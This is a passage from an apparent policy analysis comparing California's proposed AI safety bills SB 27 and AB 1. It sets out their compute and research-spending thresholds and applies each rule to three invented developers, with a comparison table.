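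Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 because they want AI development to slow down, and have advised one of its sponsors. Their main complaint is that the bill covers too little. The cap and the waiting period apply only to models above 10^25, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. They argue that a new model just under the threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that a wait of several months would allow.

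That seems too pessimistic given the efficiency estimates discussed earlier. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every nine months, then after a six-month wait, a new model trained with just under 10^25 would match an older one trained with about 1.6 x 10^25. To match one trained with 10^26, developers would need a tenfold efficiency gain in six months, so the required compute would have to halve more than once every two months. Automated research might eventually make progress that fast, and SB 27 is meant to prepare for that. The exemption is therefore a more serious flaw in the longer term than in April 2027.

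Lifland and colleagues also note that only research on models above 10^25 counts toward the $1 billion. A company could fall outside the law by moving enough of its research to smaller models, however much it spent in total. Counting all general-purpose AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule does, would close this gap.

White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. Congress convenes a day earlier. Newsweek notes that if Congress adopted the draft Great American AI Act as written, the federal law could conflict with some of California's requirements for testing and controlling AI development.

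### Three developers under each rule

Three invented companies show how the designs differ:

- An efficient large firm has trained a leading model with 5 x 10^25 operations. It earns $2 billion a year and spends $1.5 billion on research, nearly all of it on models above 10^25.
- A start-up has trained a model with 2 x 10^25. It earns $20 million and spends $60 million on research.
- A second large firm has trained a model with 5 x 10^26. It earns $10 billion and spends $8 billion on research.

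None of them has trained anything larger. The relative threshold is a tenth of Astra's estimated compute. The table assumes that AB 1 keeps SB 53's $500 million revenue test.

| Design | Efficient large firm, 5 x 10^25 | Start-up, 2 x 10^25 | Large firm, 5 x 10^26 | Status known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Yes |
| Fixed line at 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Yes |
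| A tenth of the largest run | Exempt | Exempt | Covered, until a larger run passes 5 x 10^27 | Only if competitors' figures are known |
| Capability threshold alone | Depends on tests | Depends on tests | Depends on tests | No |
| $1 billion in research spending | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Yes |
| Light duties at 10^25, heavy at 10^26 | Light duties | Light duties | Heavy duties | Yes |
| AB 1 | Heavy duties | Light duties | Heavy duties | Yes |
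| SB 27 | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Mostly |

The spending rule and SB 27 cover both leading firms but not the start-up, which is the result most people on either side of the dispute say they want. AB 1 comes close, and through its light duties the state would at least learn that the start-up's model exists.

The rankings change if the efficient firm becomes more efficient. If the compute it needs halves every nine months, then in about 21 months it could reproduce its model with fewer than 10^25 operations. Every compute threshold in the table would then miss the new version, and SB 27's limits on research would no longer apply. The plain spending rule would still cover the firm, because better methods do not reduce its research budget.

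If instead the start-up's model is unusually good at designing pathogens, the spending rule and SB 27 still don't cover it. A fixed threshold of 10^25 operations imposes the full duties. AB 1 and the two-level compute rule impose only light ones, although AB 1's emergency powers might let the state intervene. If the start-up had used 9 x 10^24 operations, only the capability threshold would apply. A power to designate individual models, like the European Commission's, would help here, but officials could use it only after someone discovered what the model could do.
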